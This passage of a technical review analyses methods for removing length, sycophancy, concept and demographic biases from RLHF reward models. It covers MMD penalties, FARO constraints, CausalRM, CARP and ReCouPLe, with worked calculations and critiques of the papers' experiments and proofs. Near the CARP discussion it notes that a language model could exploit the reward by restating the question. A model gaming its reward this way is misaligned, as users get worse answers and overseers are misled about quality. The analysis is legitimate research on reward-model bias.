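If $\mathcal{F}$ were too rich, some function would separate almost any two finite samples, even two from the same distribution. Gretton and colleagues therefore restrict it with a kernel $k(a,b)$, which measures how similar two values are. $\mathcal{F}$ contains the functions of norm at most 1 in the space that the kernel generates, and the squared distance then has a simple form:

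$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')].$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $b$ and $b'$ are independent draws from $Q$. The formula compares the similarity of rewards within each group with their similarity across groups. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel of width $w$, $k(a,b) = \exp(-(a-b)^2/2w^2)$. With this kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

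Suppose short answers receive a reward of 0 or 1 equally often, long answers receive 1 or 2 equally often, and $w = 1$. The kernel is 1 for equal rewards, 0.607 for rewards that differ by 1, and 0.135 for rewards that differ by 2.

1. Two draws from the short answers are equal half the time, so their average similarity is $(1 + 0.607)/2 = 0.803$. The same holds for the long answers.
2. A short and a long answer have an average similarity of $(0.607 + 0.135 + 1 + 0.607)/4 = 0.587$.
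3. The squared MMD is $0.803 - 2 \times 0.587 + 0.803 = 0.43$.

For the two groups with equal averages, the squared MMD is 0.35, so the penalty also detects differences in spread.

The squared MMD depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing every reward in the example by ten lowers it from 0.43 to 0.01 without changing any rankings. If the long answers earned 10 or 11, it would be 1.61, and bringing them one point closer would hardly change it, so the penalty would provide almost no training signal. The preference loss pushes margins up during training, so a kernel width that suits the rewards at the start may not suit them later. Wang and colleagues mention Gaussian kernels as an example but don't report a width.

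### The training loss

A feature such as length takes too many values to compare each with every other, so Wang and colleagues sort responses into $M$ bins. If $P_m$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$, the loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))\big] + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}^2(P_m, P_{m'}).$$

This is the marginal penalty, which Wang and colleagues call unconditional. The conditional penalty computes the same sum separately for chosen and rejected responses.

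The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between fitting the preferences and removing the difference between groups. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), which uses a different penalty, reports that the reward stayed strongly correlated with the unwanted feature at a weight of 0.1, while at a weight of 10 the correlation disappeared but accuracy on RewardBench dropped sharply. In the loss of Wang and colleagues, the right weight also depends on the number of bins. Ten bins make 90 ordered pairs and thirty make 870, so unless the sum is divided by the number of pairs, the same $\lambda$ can penalise a given difference almost ten times as heavily with thirty bins as with ten.

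Wang and colleagues are inconsistent about what the penalty applies to. They first define $f(x,y)$ as the model's internal representation of the prompt and response, and describe computing its distribution in each bin, but their loss uses the reward $r(x,y)$ instead. Matching representations is the stricter requirement, because if two groups have the same distribution of representations, any reward computed from them also has the same distribution. Matching rewards still allows the network to represent length, as long as the rewards have the same distribution in each group. The stricter penalty would also remove some information from the representation that the reward barely uses.

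An appendix extends the method to DPO, where the language model's own probabilities supply the reward. According to the text, the penalty applies to this implicit reward, but the formula penalises differences in the raw ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ instead of its logarithm. In theory the two are equivalent, because the ratio has the same distribution in every group exactly when its logarithm does. But with a Gaussian kernel of width 1, ratios of 0.001 and 0.1 are almost indistinguishable, although their implicit rewards differ greatly.

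### Which penalty suits the flattery data

The choice between the two penalties matters most when the unwanted feature predicts the label. In the sycophancy data, for example, "Yes, you are right." opens the chosen answer in 80% of pairs and the rejected answer in the other 20%. The table lists the penalties for three simple rewards, using a Gaussian kernel of width 1 and counting each pair of groups once.

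| Reward | Marginal penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a correct answer, nothing for the phrase | 0.28 | 0 |
| 1 for a correct answer, −0.6 for the phrase | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| Nothing for a correct answer, 1 for the phrase | 0.79 | 1.57 |

The reward in the top row is what a developer wants. It incurs a marginal penalty only because answers with the phrase are more often correct, and no conditional penalty. The marginal penalty almost disappears if the model subtracts 0.6 from the reward of answers with the phrase, but this introduces a new bias in the opposite direction.

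Fairness researchers had already found this problem. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that demographic parity, the counterpart of the marginal condition, rules out a perfect predictor whenever the true outcome correlates with the group, while equalized odds, the counterpart of the conditional one, always permits it. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, show that if a classifier satisfies demographic parity, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' base rates. For the phrase data that difference is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, so such a classifier, labelling single answers as correct or incorrect, would have an average error rate of at least 30% across the two groups.

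A reward model can avoid this bound because it only has to rank the two answers in each pair. With the 0.6 deduction for the phrase, the chosen answer still wins every pair, by 0.4 if it contains the phrase and by 1.6 if it doesn't. Accuracy on the training pairs would therefore not reveal the damage, but given two correct answers, the model would prefer the one without the phrase.

To test the penalties, Wang and colleagues built 1,727 examples from an existing sycophancy dataset. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on the chosen answers and general dialogue data, trained the reward models on the pairs, and then trained the language model with PPO. For each test prompt they sampled 50 responses. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase, averaged over three PPO runs.

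| Reward model | Prompts with the phrase in all 50 responses |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Marginal penalty | 62.64% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

The ranking fits the calculation, since only the conditional penalty targets the phrase without also penalising a reward for correctness. But a strong marginal penalty should have taught the reward model to score responses lower for using the phrase, making the phrase rarer than with a neutral reward. Perhaps the best $\lambda$ for the marginal penalty was too small for that. Wang and colleagues tried eight values from 0 to 10, but don't say which ones produced these results. Shrinking all the rewards would also lower the marginal penalty. PPO would then tend to move the language model less from its starting point, which already used the phrase by default.

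The measure may also exaggerate the improvement. If a model used the phrase at the same rate on every prompt, a rate of 99.8% would give a score of 92.67%, and 96.8% would give 19.78%. The conditional model's true rate could be much lower if the rate varies between prompts, but it can't be below 19.78%. The average share of responses with the phrase would be easier to interpret, and so would the accuracy of the answers, which the paper doesn't report for this test.

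### A penalty in the reward model against a penalty in PPO

For length, Wang and colleagues compared their method with the simplest remedy, a penalty for each token during PPO. They used the Alpaca data, which consists of instructions with preferred and rejected responses, and again started from Llama-3 8B. They trained 60 language models with their method, using 10, 20 or 30 bins, five values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 100 and four KL coefficients. For the baseline, they trained 56 models with an ordinary reward model, varying the length penalty, the learning rate and the KL coefficient.

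They plot each model's score against its response length, and both the marginal and the conditional penalty do better than the baseline, which penalises length. The causal reward models also do better on the Pareto front, which consists of the models that no other model beats on both length and score. Comparing both measures is sensible because any method can shorten responses by making them worse. The search was thorough for both methods, but the 60 models used 15 different reward models while the baseline seems to have used one, so some of the advantage could come from having more chances to get a good reward model.

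The score is 50 plus the percentage of comparisons won against the model before PPO, minus the percentage lost. A model that wins 60% of comparisons and loses 40% therefore scores 70, so the scores are not ordinary win rates.

Wang and colleagues also ranked 50 responses per prompt with reward models trained at different penalty weights $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ rose, the models ranked shorter responses higher. They interpret this as a reduction in length bias, which is reasonable at first, but at the highest weights a reward model that preferred short answers would produce the same trend. Distinguishing correction from overcorrection would require knowing how good the shorter responses were.

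### Reviews that mention food

The third test is for concept bias, where a model relies on a topic to predict a label. Wang and colleagues took reviews from Yelp, IMDB and Amazon's shoe department and filtered them so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food on Yelp. Each prompt contains a review to classify as negative or positive, the chosen response is the correct word and the rejected response is the wrong one. Bias@C measures how much the presence of a concept shifts predictions towards "positive", and zero is ideal. The table averages the absolute value of this bias over each dataset's three concepts.

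| Dataset and reward model | Accuracy without the concept | Accuracy with the concept | Size of Bias@C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, ordinary | 69.0 | 70.1 | 13.9 |
| Yelp, marginal | 97.2 | 97.7 | 3.8 |
| Yelp, conditional | 98.1 | 98.6 | 0.6 |
| IMDB, ordinary | 74.4 | 73.9 | 18.2 |
| IMDB, marginal | 87.9 | 88.0 | 11.7 |
| IMDB, conditional | 60.6 | 57.6 | 6.2 |
| Amazon, ordinary | 59.5 | 67.0 | 9.9 |
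| Amazon, marginal | 58.3 | 65.3 | 2.3 |
| Amazon, conditional | 84.2 | 82.4 | 1.8 |

The conditional penalty leaves less bias than the marginal one for eight of the nine concepts. The design of the data can explain why. Each review comes with one right and one wrong answer, so half of the answers are chosen whether or not the review mentions food, and both penalties are zero for a reward based on correctness. A reward based on the shortcut gives 1 to "positive" if the review mentions food and 1 to "negative" if it doesn't. Exactly one of the two answers to every review earns 1, so the distribution of rewards is the same with and without food, and the marginal penalty is also zero. The distributions differ among chosen answers, however. Every review that doesn't mention food is negative, so its chosen answer always earns 1, while the chosen answer to a negative review that mentions food earns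 0.

The marginal penalty should have done little by this argument, but it reduced the bias for all nine concepts. This may be because the code applies the penalty to the internal representation, as part of the paper describes. The penalty could then remove information about food from the representation even when the rewards already match.

On IMDB, the conditional model's accuracy fell 14 to 16 points below the ordinary model's. Its low bias there is less impressive because a classifier that guessed at random would have no bias. Wang and colleagues used a weight of 0.3 for this model and 0.1 for the conditional models on the other two datasets, so the penalty may have been too strong. They describe the result as a trade-off between the variants and leave it for future work, but Yelp and Amazon don't show this trade-off. On Amazon the conditional model was much more accurate, and the marginal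 model was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one.

The ordinary models' accuracy is surprisingly low for eight-billion-parameter language models that had just been trained on sentiment labels. For one Amazon concept, it was 38.3% on reviews without the concept, which is worse than guessing would give on balanced data. The paper doesn't report accuracy before PPO or variation between runs, so some of the large differences may be due to PPO runs that went badly.

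### Sixty demographic groups

Wang and colleagues last tested whether the penalty can reduce discrimination. They selected 35,567 dialogues containing demographic terms from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and formed 60 bins by combining four age groups, three gender groups and five racial groups. They tested the resulting language models on DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions on 70 topics, such as whether a patient should get priority for a kidney transplant. Explicit versions of a question state the person's race and gender, while implicit versions only suggest them through a name. The scores are coefficients that measure how strongly the decision depends on each attribute, so lower is better.

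| Model | Explicit, average | Implicit gender | Implicit race | Implicit age | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.007 | 0.227 | 0.251 | 0.523 | 0.171 |
| Ordinary reward | 0.018 | 0.181 | 0.230 | 0.261 | 0.121 |
| Conditional penalty | 0.009 | 0.264 | 0.181 | 0.060 | 0.084 |
| Marginal penalty | 0.009 | 0.070 | 0.213 | 0.036 | 0.058 |

Both penalties lower the overall score, and GPT-4o's comparisons on 1,000 ordinary prompts showed little loss of general quality. Most of the improvement comes from age, and the conditional penalty made implicit gender discrimination worse. The conditional penalty's overall score should be about 0.089, because its three implicit scores average 0.168, not the 0.158 in the paper's table.

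Unlike in the sycophancy test, the marginal penalty did better here than the conditional penalty. A demographic term in the prompt applies to both the chosen and the rejected response, so half of the responses in every group are chosen and the marginal condition does not conflict with a good reward. The conditional penalty splits the data into twice as many groups, which makes each estimate noisier. That could explain the difference, although neither result comes with a measure of uncertainty.

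These bins also show how hard it can be to measure the feature. Wang and colleagues assign groups by keyword, and the lists include "old", "white" and "black", which often describe things other than people. "Gay" and "lesbian" count as non-binary gender terms. A dialogue that mentions only a woman has no obvious place among the 60 combinations of age, gender and race. The penalty can equalise rewards only across the groups that have been defined, so it can't act on a feature that nobody records, and if the keywords group dialogues about old people with dialogues about old cars, part of the real difference will remain.

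### Few responses in each bin

Training estimates the MMD from the responses in each batch, and dividing a batch into bins can leave very few responses in each bin. In the length experiment, a batch had 128 pairs, with 16 on each processor. If each processor computes the penalty on its own 32 responses, each bin holds about three responses when there are ten bins and about one when there are thirty. The conditional penalty halves these numbers.

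Gretton and colleagues give two ways to estimate the squared MMD from samples. The biased version includes the similarity of each value with itself, which is always 1, so it tends to be too high. The unbiased version leaves those terms out, so it needs at least two responses per bin and can be negative. The difference is large in small samples. For example, if a batch contains two short answers with rewards 0 and 1 and two long answers with rewards 1 and 2, the biased estimate is 0.43 and the unbiased one is 0.04.

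With one response in each of two bins, the biased estimate is $2 - 2k(r,r')$, which falls as the two rewards get closer. The penalty therefore pulls together the rewards of any two responses in different length bins, whether or not the bins' reward distributions differ. These can include the chosen and rejected responses of the same pair, whose margin the preference loss increases. Adding responses to each bin reduces the problem slowly. If rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the biased estimate with 16 responses per bin averages 0.05 even when long and short answers have identical reward distributions. A real difference of half a standard deviation between the bins' mean rewards would add about the same amount.

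Wang and colleagues don't say which estimator they used, but they explain that they grouped the demographic terms to stabilise training, so they were aware of the difficulty. Larger batches or a running store of recent rewards for each bin would help. Fewer bins would also help, but the penalty ignores differences within a bin, so with two length bins a model could still favour a 900-word answer over a 500-word one.

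### Comparing rewards across prompts

The bins mix responses to different prompts, but training on pairs teaches a reward model only to compare responses to the same prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) stresses that rewards under different prompts need not share a scale, because adding a constant to every reward under one prompt leaves the preference loss unchanged.

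This gives the reward model an easy way to avoid the penalty when the unwanted feature is in the prompt. Suppose responses to prompts that mention women earn one point less on average. The reward model can add one point to all of them, which equalises the averages without changing any preference between two responses to the same prompt. The change would not affect a language model trained with GRPO either, since GRPO compares each reward with the others for the same prompt.

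Both penalties can also be zero when the reward model's preferences differ between groups, because the differences cancel as in the earlier example of type A and type B answers. Demir and colleagues describe a reward model that prefers a warm tone in replies to prompts about one group and a direct list in replies to prompts about another. If every pair contrasts the two styles and the model always gives the favoured one a reward of 1 and the other 0, the marginal penalty is zero. If the raters share the prejudice, the conditional penalty is zero too.

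Demir and colleagues therefore apply the correction while training the language model. They build about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender and label whether the difference matters for the answer. When it doesn't matter, they sample responses to both prompts, swap the demographic words in one set, and score both sets under the same prompt. Training then penalises the squared gap between the two sets' average rewards. Scoring under one prompt removes the problem of scale, but it requires matched prompts, which Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid. The swap is also much harder for length than for gender, since it means rewriting a 400-word answer in 50 words instead of changing "she" to "he".

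### Constraints with a stated tolerance

The weight $\lambda$ has no direct meaning, so a developer can't tell from it how large a difference will remain. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, let the developer set the permitted difference. Their method, FARO, uses the probability $p$ that the reward model assigns to the human choice in each pair. If $q_i$ is the average of $p$ for demographic group $i$, the demographic parity version requires

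$$|q_1 - q_i| \le \gamma_i \quad \text{for every other group } i,$$

where group 1 serves as the reference. With $\gamma_i = 0.05$ for every group, no group's average may differ from the reference by more than five percentage points, and no two groups may differ by more than ten. Training alternates between two steps. One fits the reward model to the preferences plus a weighted sum of the violations, and the other raises the weight on any constraint that the model still violates. The developer therefore doesn't have to search for a good $\lambda$.

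Because $p$ depends on the margin, adding a constant to all rewards under a prompt has no effect on the constraint, so a model can't satisfy it that way, as it can with the penalty of Wang and colleagues. But FARO equalises how well the model predicts raters' choices in each group, and those choices may be unfair. In the example of the warm tone and the direct list, a model that reproduced the raters' prejudice equally well for both groups would satisfy the constraint.

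FARO has two other versions, whose definitions are weaker than their names suggest. The equalized odds version compares groups separately for pairs that the model ranks correctly and pairs that it ranks wrongly, so it conditions on whether the model is correct rather than on an independent label. The counterfactual fairness version compares groups that share an attribute the model may use, such as age. It doesn't establish counterfactual invariance because it never compares a response with its counterfactual.

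Choi and colleagues offer a guarantee, which Wang and colleagues do not. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the remaining violation beyond the permitted tolerance is at most, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors,

$$\rho + R\,T^{-1/2} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n_{\min}}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the error from fitting the reward model imperfectly in each round, $T$ is the number of rounds, $R$ is the largest weight a constraint can have, and $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group. More computation reduces the first two terms, but halving the last takes four times as many examples from the smallest group, which is a concern when the data is split into 60 groups.

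The proof does not cover neural networks because it relies on convexity. The guarantee is for a model whose weights are the average of the weights from all $T$ rounds, and convexity ensures that this model violates the constraints no more than the individual models do on average. Without convexity, this can fail. For example, suppose a model's margin is always 1 for group A and is the product $uv$ of two weights for group B. The settings $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both give group B a margin of 1, so they treat the groups equally. Their average is $(0,0)$, which gives group B a margin of 0. The averaged model then assigns the human choice a probability of 0.73 in group A and 0.50 in group B. The published algorithm starts each round from new random weights, which makes such a mismatch more likely. Picking one of the $T$ models at random for each query would avoid the need for convexity, because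 only the average violation would then matter.

The proof also assumes that differences in average probability are at least as large as differences in accuracy, which isn't always true. If the model gives the human choice a probability of 0.51 on every pair in one group and 0.49 on every pair in another, the averages differ by 0.02, but the model ranks every pair correctly in the first group and none in the second.

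Choi and colleagues also present a theorem that a language model trained on a FARO reward will be at least as fair as one trained on an ordinary reward, apart from a small error. They argue that a smaller violation in the reward must lead to a smaller violation in the language model. That doesn't follow, because the constraint concerns only the kinds of pairs in the preference data, and reinforcement learning can find responses unlike any in that data. They also show that fairness can deteriorate by at most $\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the divergence from the starting model. Violations can't exceed 1, so this bound is useless once the divergence reaches 0.5.

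The experiments are more encouraging than the proofs. On census data about employment, the demographic parity version had a gap between groups of 0.007, compared with 0.037 for an unconstrained classifier, and was slightly more accurate. Choi and colleagues then trained reward models on PRISM, a preference dataset that records raters' demographics, and used them to pick answers on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. The table shows the bias score on ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information.

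| Starting model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

Bias fell in all nine cases, and accuracy on the same questions changed by less than 1.5 points for Gemma and Qwen and rose by about 2 to 4 points for Phi. But the baseline is the original language model rather than a reward model trained on PRISM without constraints, so training on PRISM might have reduced the bias by itself. That could explain the equalized odds results, where bias fell by only 0.6 to 1.8 points. The differences between the three versions are better evidence that the constraints matter, since all three used the same data. For Gemma, the demographic parity version cut the bias by about eight points, over four times as much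 as the equalized odds version.

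## Separating relevant from irrelevant information inside the model

A penalty on reward distributions works only for a feature that someone has recorded for every response. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 instead divide the network's internal representation of a response into a part that is allowed to affect the reward and a part that isn't. Most of them rely on training to sort information into the two parts. Preference data alone can't determine the right division, so each method also needs an assumption from outside the data.

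### Two channels in CausalRM

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, propose CausalRM, which is unrelated to the causal reward model of Wang and colleagues despite its name. An ordinary reward model computes its score from $h$, the vector that the network's last layer produces at the final token. CausalRM encodes $h$ as two random vectors, a causal part $z_c$ with 128 numbers and a non-causal part $z_n$ with 512. A linear layer computes the reward from $z_c$ alone. With the published weights, the loss is

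$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}^{c} + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}^{n} + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} - 0.05\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}.$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss on the rewards.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}^{c}$ is the KL divergence between the distribution of $z_c$ for each response and a standard normal distribution. It puts a price on every bit of information that $z_c$ carries about $h$, so $z_c$ should keep only what helps to predict preferences.
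- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}^{n}$ puts the same price on information in $z_n$.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the squared error when a linear decoder rebuilds $h$ from both parts. It gives the encoder a reason to keep irrelevant information somewhere instead of discarding it.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the preference loss of an adversary, a second linear layer that tries to predict the choice from $z_n$. The adversary minimises this loss and the encoder maximises it. A gradient reversal layer makes this possible by flipping the sign of the gradient on its way back to the encoder.

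The adversary keeps information that predicts preferences out of $z_n$. If such information leaked into $z_n$, the reward would only become less accurate, because the reward layer doesn't use $z_n$. Spurious information in $z_c$, however, would bias the reward, and the adversary may encourage this. For example, if longer responses are usually preferred, length predicts the choice, so the adversary pushes length out of $z_n$ while the preference loss draws it into $z_c$.

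Only the penalty on information in $z_c$ discourages the model from keeping length there, and this penalty is small. Storing a normally distributed length to within a tenth of its standard deviation takes about 2.3 nats (a unit of information) per response, which adds 0.005 to the loss for a pair. If the longer response wins 80% of pairs, knowing which one is longer lowers the preference loss by 0.19, about forty times the added penalty.

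### Length in mathematics and a stock phrase in dialogue

The experiments are more favourable than this argument suggests. For mathematics, Yang and colleagues trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. For dialogue, they used HH-RLHF and added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. In the dialogue tests, the phrase opened 30% of both chosen and rejected answers. They call this sycophantic bias, but the phrase doesn't agree with anything the user said, so the experiment tests the effect of a stock opening.

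The table gives percentage accuracy on test pairs from the training source and from other datasets. InfoRM is an earlier method that compresses the whole representation without dividing it. ODIN and the MMD penalty had an advantage because the feature to remove was specified for them.

| Reward model | Maths, same source | Maths, other datasets | Phrase, same source | Phrase, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
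| Ordinary | 67.9 | 83.0 | 59.2 | 53.9 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 | 82.5 | 66.8 | 57.3 |
| ODIN | 68.8 | 83.2 | 66.7 | 57.5 |
| MMD penalty | 69.3 | 83.6 | 67.1 | 57.9 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 85.6 | 70.6 | 61.2 |

On test pairs from the same source, CausalRM scored 1.7 points lower than a version trained without the phrase, while the ordinary model lost 11.4 points. If the phrase appeared independently in the two answers, only 42% of test pairs had it in exactly one, and an ordinary model that followed the phrase on those pairs but ranked the rest as accurately as one trained without it would have scored 62%. The actual model scored 59.2%, so the phrase may also have kept it from learning other features properly.

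To measure length bias, Yang and colleagues grouped correct solutions by length and compared the average normalised reward in each group. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for the MMD penalty, 0.12 for ODIN and 0.14 for InfoRM. The baselines tended to give longer solutions lower rewards. Some of this pattern may reflect legitimate uncertainty, because harder problems need longer solutions. Equal averages also don't prove that the reward is invariant to length.

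Yang and colleagues got better evidence by editing individual solutions. When they replaced the final answer in correct solutions with a wrong one, changing nothing else, CausalRM lowered its reward in 86.1% of cases and the ordinary model did so in 65.0%. When they put the right answer into incorrect solutions, CausalRM raised its reward in 86.6% of cases and the ordinary model in 63.7%. The second edit is a useful control because the new answer contradicts the working, so a model that only checked for consistency would tend to lower its reward. Padding or shortening the same solutions would have tested length bias just as directly.

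It is unclear why CausalRM relies so little on the phrase. The adversary helps, since removing it lowered accuracy with the phrase by 3.3 points on the same source and 4.0 points on other datasets. But removing the penalty on information in $z_n$, which the final reward does not use, lowered accuracy by 6.7 and 2.2 points. Removing both information penalties lowered accuracy on the same source to 46.0%, which is below chance. Some of the benefit may therefore come from more stable training rather than from separating causes correctly.

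### Recovering the prompt from the answer

CARP, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, measures how easily a program can work out the prompt from the answer. A sparse autoencoder first turns the answer's embedding in Llama-3-8B into a code $u$ with 192 active features. A linear decoder then uses $u$ to predict $p$, the embedding of the prompt. The reconstruction error, which the paper calls the semantic alignment score, is

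$$s(x,y) = \lVert Lu + b - p \rVert^2,$$

where $L$ and $b$ are the decoder's weights. A low error means that the answer closely reflects the prompt. The decoder trains on 20,000 prompts with four answers each, three of them from different large language models. The content that these answers share should help to predict the prompt, while their quirks of style should average out.

With the decoder frozen, CARP trains the reward model on the loss

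$$-\log\sigma\big(m + \kappa\,[\,s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\,]\big),$$

where $m$ is the margin and $\kappa$ a constant. If the chosen answer has the lower error, the bracket is negative and training pushes the margin up harder than usual. If the rejected answer has the lower error, training pushes less. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the solution is the ordinary reward minus $\kappa s$.

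The paper's theory treats an answer's embedding as a sum $f(w) + g(z)$, where $w$ is the prompt's intent and $z$ is an artifact independent of the prompt. Its first theorem states that, with enough data, the decoder's weights come close to those it would learn from artifact-free answers if artifacts rarely change which features are active. The second theorem bounds how far an artifact can move the prediction for a new answer, but the bound includes a term that is about as large as the artifact's whole effect on the code and does not shrink with more data.

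A more basic problem is that the model behind the theorems gives every answer to a prompt the same $f(w)$, so two answers can differ only in their artifacts. If the decoder ignored artifacts perfectly, the chosen and rejected answers would have the same error, the bracket would be zero, and CARP would reduce to ordinary training. CARP can help only when some answers capture the intent better than others, a case the theory excludes.

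In tests on 300 preference pairs, the decoder's error was lower for the chosen answer than for a longer or more flattering rewrite of it 87.7% of the time. Training on 80,000 prompts with one answer each gave 83.3%, so the variety of answers mattered more than the number of prompts. But the error was lower for the chosen answer than for the rejected one only 48.7% of the time, which is no better than chance. The paper presents this as a welcome sign that the error doesn't copy the raters' biases, but it also means the error can't be used to tell which of two real answers is better.

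The table shows percentage accuracy on RewardBench for models trained from Gemma-2-9B-it on 70,000 pairs.

| Method | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.37 | 63.37 | 89.73 | 82.88 | 83.09 |
| RRM | 97.21 | 67.98 | 80.95 | 91.40 | 84.38 |
| CARP | 94.69 | 68.86 | 88.24 | 89.87 | 85.42 |

CARP's lead over RRM comes from Safety. With the 2B model, CARP leads by 1.1 points on the same average, but RRM leads by a point when each pair counts equally. The developers also chose $\kappa$ by its RewardBench score, which somewhat inflates CARP's result. A test with rewritten answers gives better evidence of reduced length bias. When two versions had the same content, the ordinary 9B model preferred the shorter one only 24.6% of the time and CARP 48.0%, close to the 50% expected from a model with no length preference. CARP also preferred an on-topic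 answer to one that drifted off topic in 64.2% of cases, up from 50.0%.

### A clear restatement with a wrong answer

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the two answers are "Canberra" and "You want to know which city is the capital of Australia. The capital of Australia is Sydney." The second repeats nearly the whole question, so the decoder should recover the prompt from it far more easily.

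If 95% of raters prefer "Canberra", ordinary training gives it a margin of $\log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$. Suppose the difference in reconstruction error, multiplied by $\kappa$, is 2. CARP's margin is then 0.94, and the probability that the correct answer wins falls from 0.95 to 0.72. If the product were above 2.94, the reward model would score the wrong answer higher.

The published settings allow much larger shifts, with $\kappa = 64{,}000$ for the 9B model. In the paper's example, padding an answer about tacos raises its error from 0.7713 to 0.7767, which would shift the margin by 346. Even a difference of 0.001 would shift it by 64. Unless the code rescales the errors, the "Canberra" pair would have almost no influence on training, while a pair in which the raters wrongly preferred the restatement would keep its full influence however large the margin became.

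At this scale, the extra term works mostly as a filter on the training pairs. If training reached the theoretical solution, the reconstruction error would outweigh everything else in the reward, and accuracy would probably be near chance. Training doesn't reach it because the term applies only during the second of two passes through the data.

The paper acknowledges that CARP may reward answers that are relevant but false, and it relies on the preference labels for factual accuracy. This safeguard is weak because the same loss can stop labels that favour a short, correct answer from having any effect. A language model could also exploit the reward by repeating the question. RRM's off-topic pairs would not correct this, since a restated question fits only its own prompt.

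Harmful requests cause a similar conflict, because a refusal contains less information about the request than an answer that gives instructions. CARP therefore drops the extra term when the chosen answer's error exceeds the rejected one's by more than 0.005. Raising this cut-off to 1, which in effect removed it, lowered the 2B model's Safety accuracy from 79.05% to 65.68%. Ordinary training reached 83.24%.

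### Using the reason for a preference

Raters can help to divide the representation by saying why they chose as they did. ReCouPLe, the method in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, encodes each reason with a frozen language model as a vector $\psi$. If $\phi$ represents the behaviour that the rater judged, its component along the reason is

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi^\top \psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi.$$

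The reward is the inner product of $\phi$ with an encoding of the task, so it splits into a part from $\phi_\parallel$, the component of $\phi$ along the reason, and a remainder. Training fits the preferences using the $\phi_\parallel$ part. One version also penalises any difference in the remainder between the two behaviours, while another only encourages the $\phi_\parallel$ part to differ more. A further term limits the $\phi_\parallel$ part's share of the reward so that the remainder doesn't vanish.

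ReCouPLe's tests use simulated control tasks rather than conversations with a language model. In one, a robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube always had the same colour within each task's training data, but the colours were swapped in the test pairs. For the task of picking up a cube, ReCouPLe's reward model gave the preferred behaviour the higher reward in 82.0% of these pairs, compared with 60.0% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same two tasks. When only a quarter of the training pairs came with reasons, ReCouPLe's figure was 78.3%.

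The stated reason only partly explains why the encoder learns size rather than colour. The vector for "the cube is larger" is a fixed direction, and a trainable encoder could place redness along it just as well as size. Size is favoured because the larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others, while the reason stayed the same. Developers of language models would likewise need reasons that recur in settings where length or formatting would favour the other response.

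### Why the data cannot settle the division

Suppose accuracy $a$ and length $\ell$ are independent and follow standard normal distributions. Now define

$$a' = \frac{a+\ell}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \ell' = \frac{a-\ell}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The variables $a'$ and $\ell'$ are also independent and standard normal, and together they contain the same information as accuracy and length. A model built on either pair can therefore describe the responses equally well.

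Preference labels don't necessarily help separate accuracy from length. If raters give the two equal weight, $a'$ predicts their choices and $\ell'$ adds no information. CausalRM's loss would then be low with $a'$ as the causal part, even though half of $a'$ is length, because the reward layer could predict the choices, the adversary would fail and the decoder could rebuild $h$. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add that a learned representation can also fail by leaving out any real cause of the reward, because this biases the estimated effects of the others.

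*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* proposes two ways to separate relevant from irrelevant information, one using a recorded proxy for the spurious feature and the other using several raters. The table lists the assumption behind each method and a case where it would fail.

| Method | Assumption that settles the division | Case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| CausalRM | Spurious features vary between several environments, while the effect of quality stays the same | All the training pairs come from one environment |
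| CARP | Artifacts are independent of the prompt | Answers to maths questions contain LaTeX, which helps to recover the prompt |
| ReCouPLe | Raters give their real reasons, and these recur where the spurious feature differs | Length sways raters who sincerely cite thoroughness |
| Recorded stand-in | Everything relevant is independent of the stand-in | Accurate answers tend to be longer |
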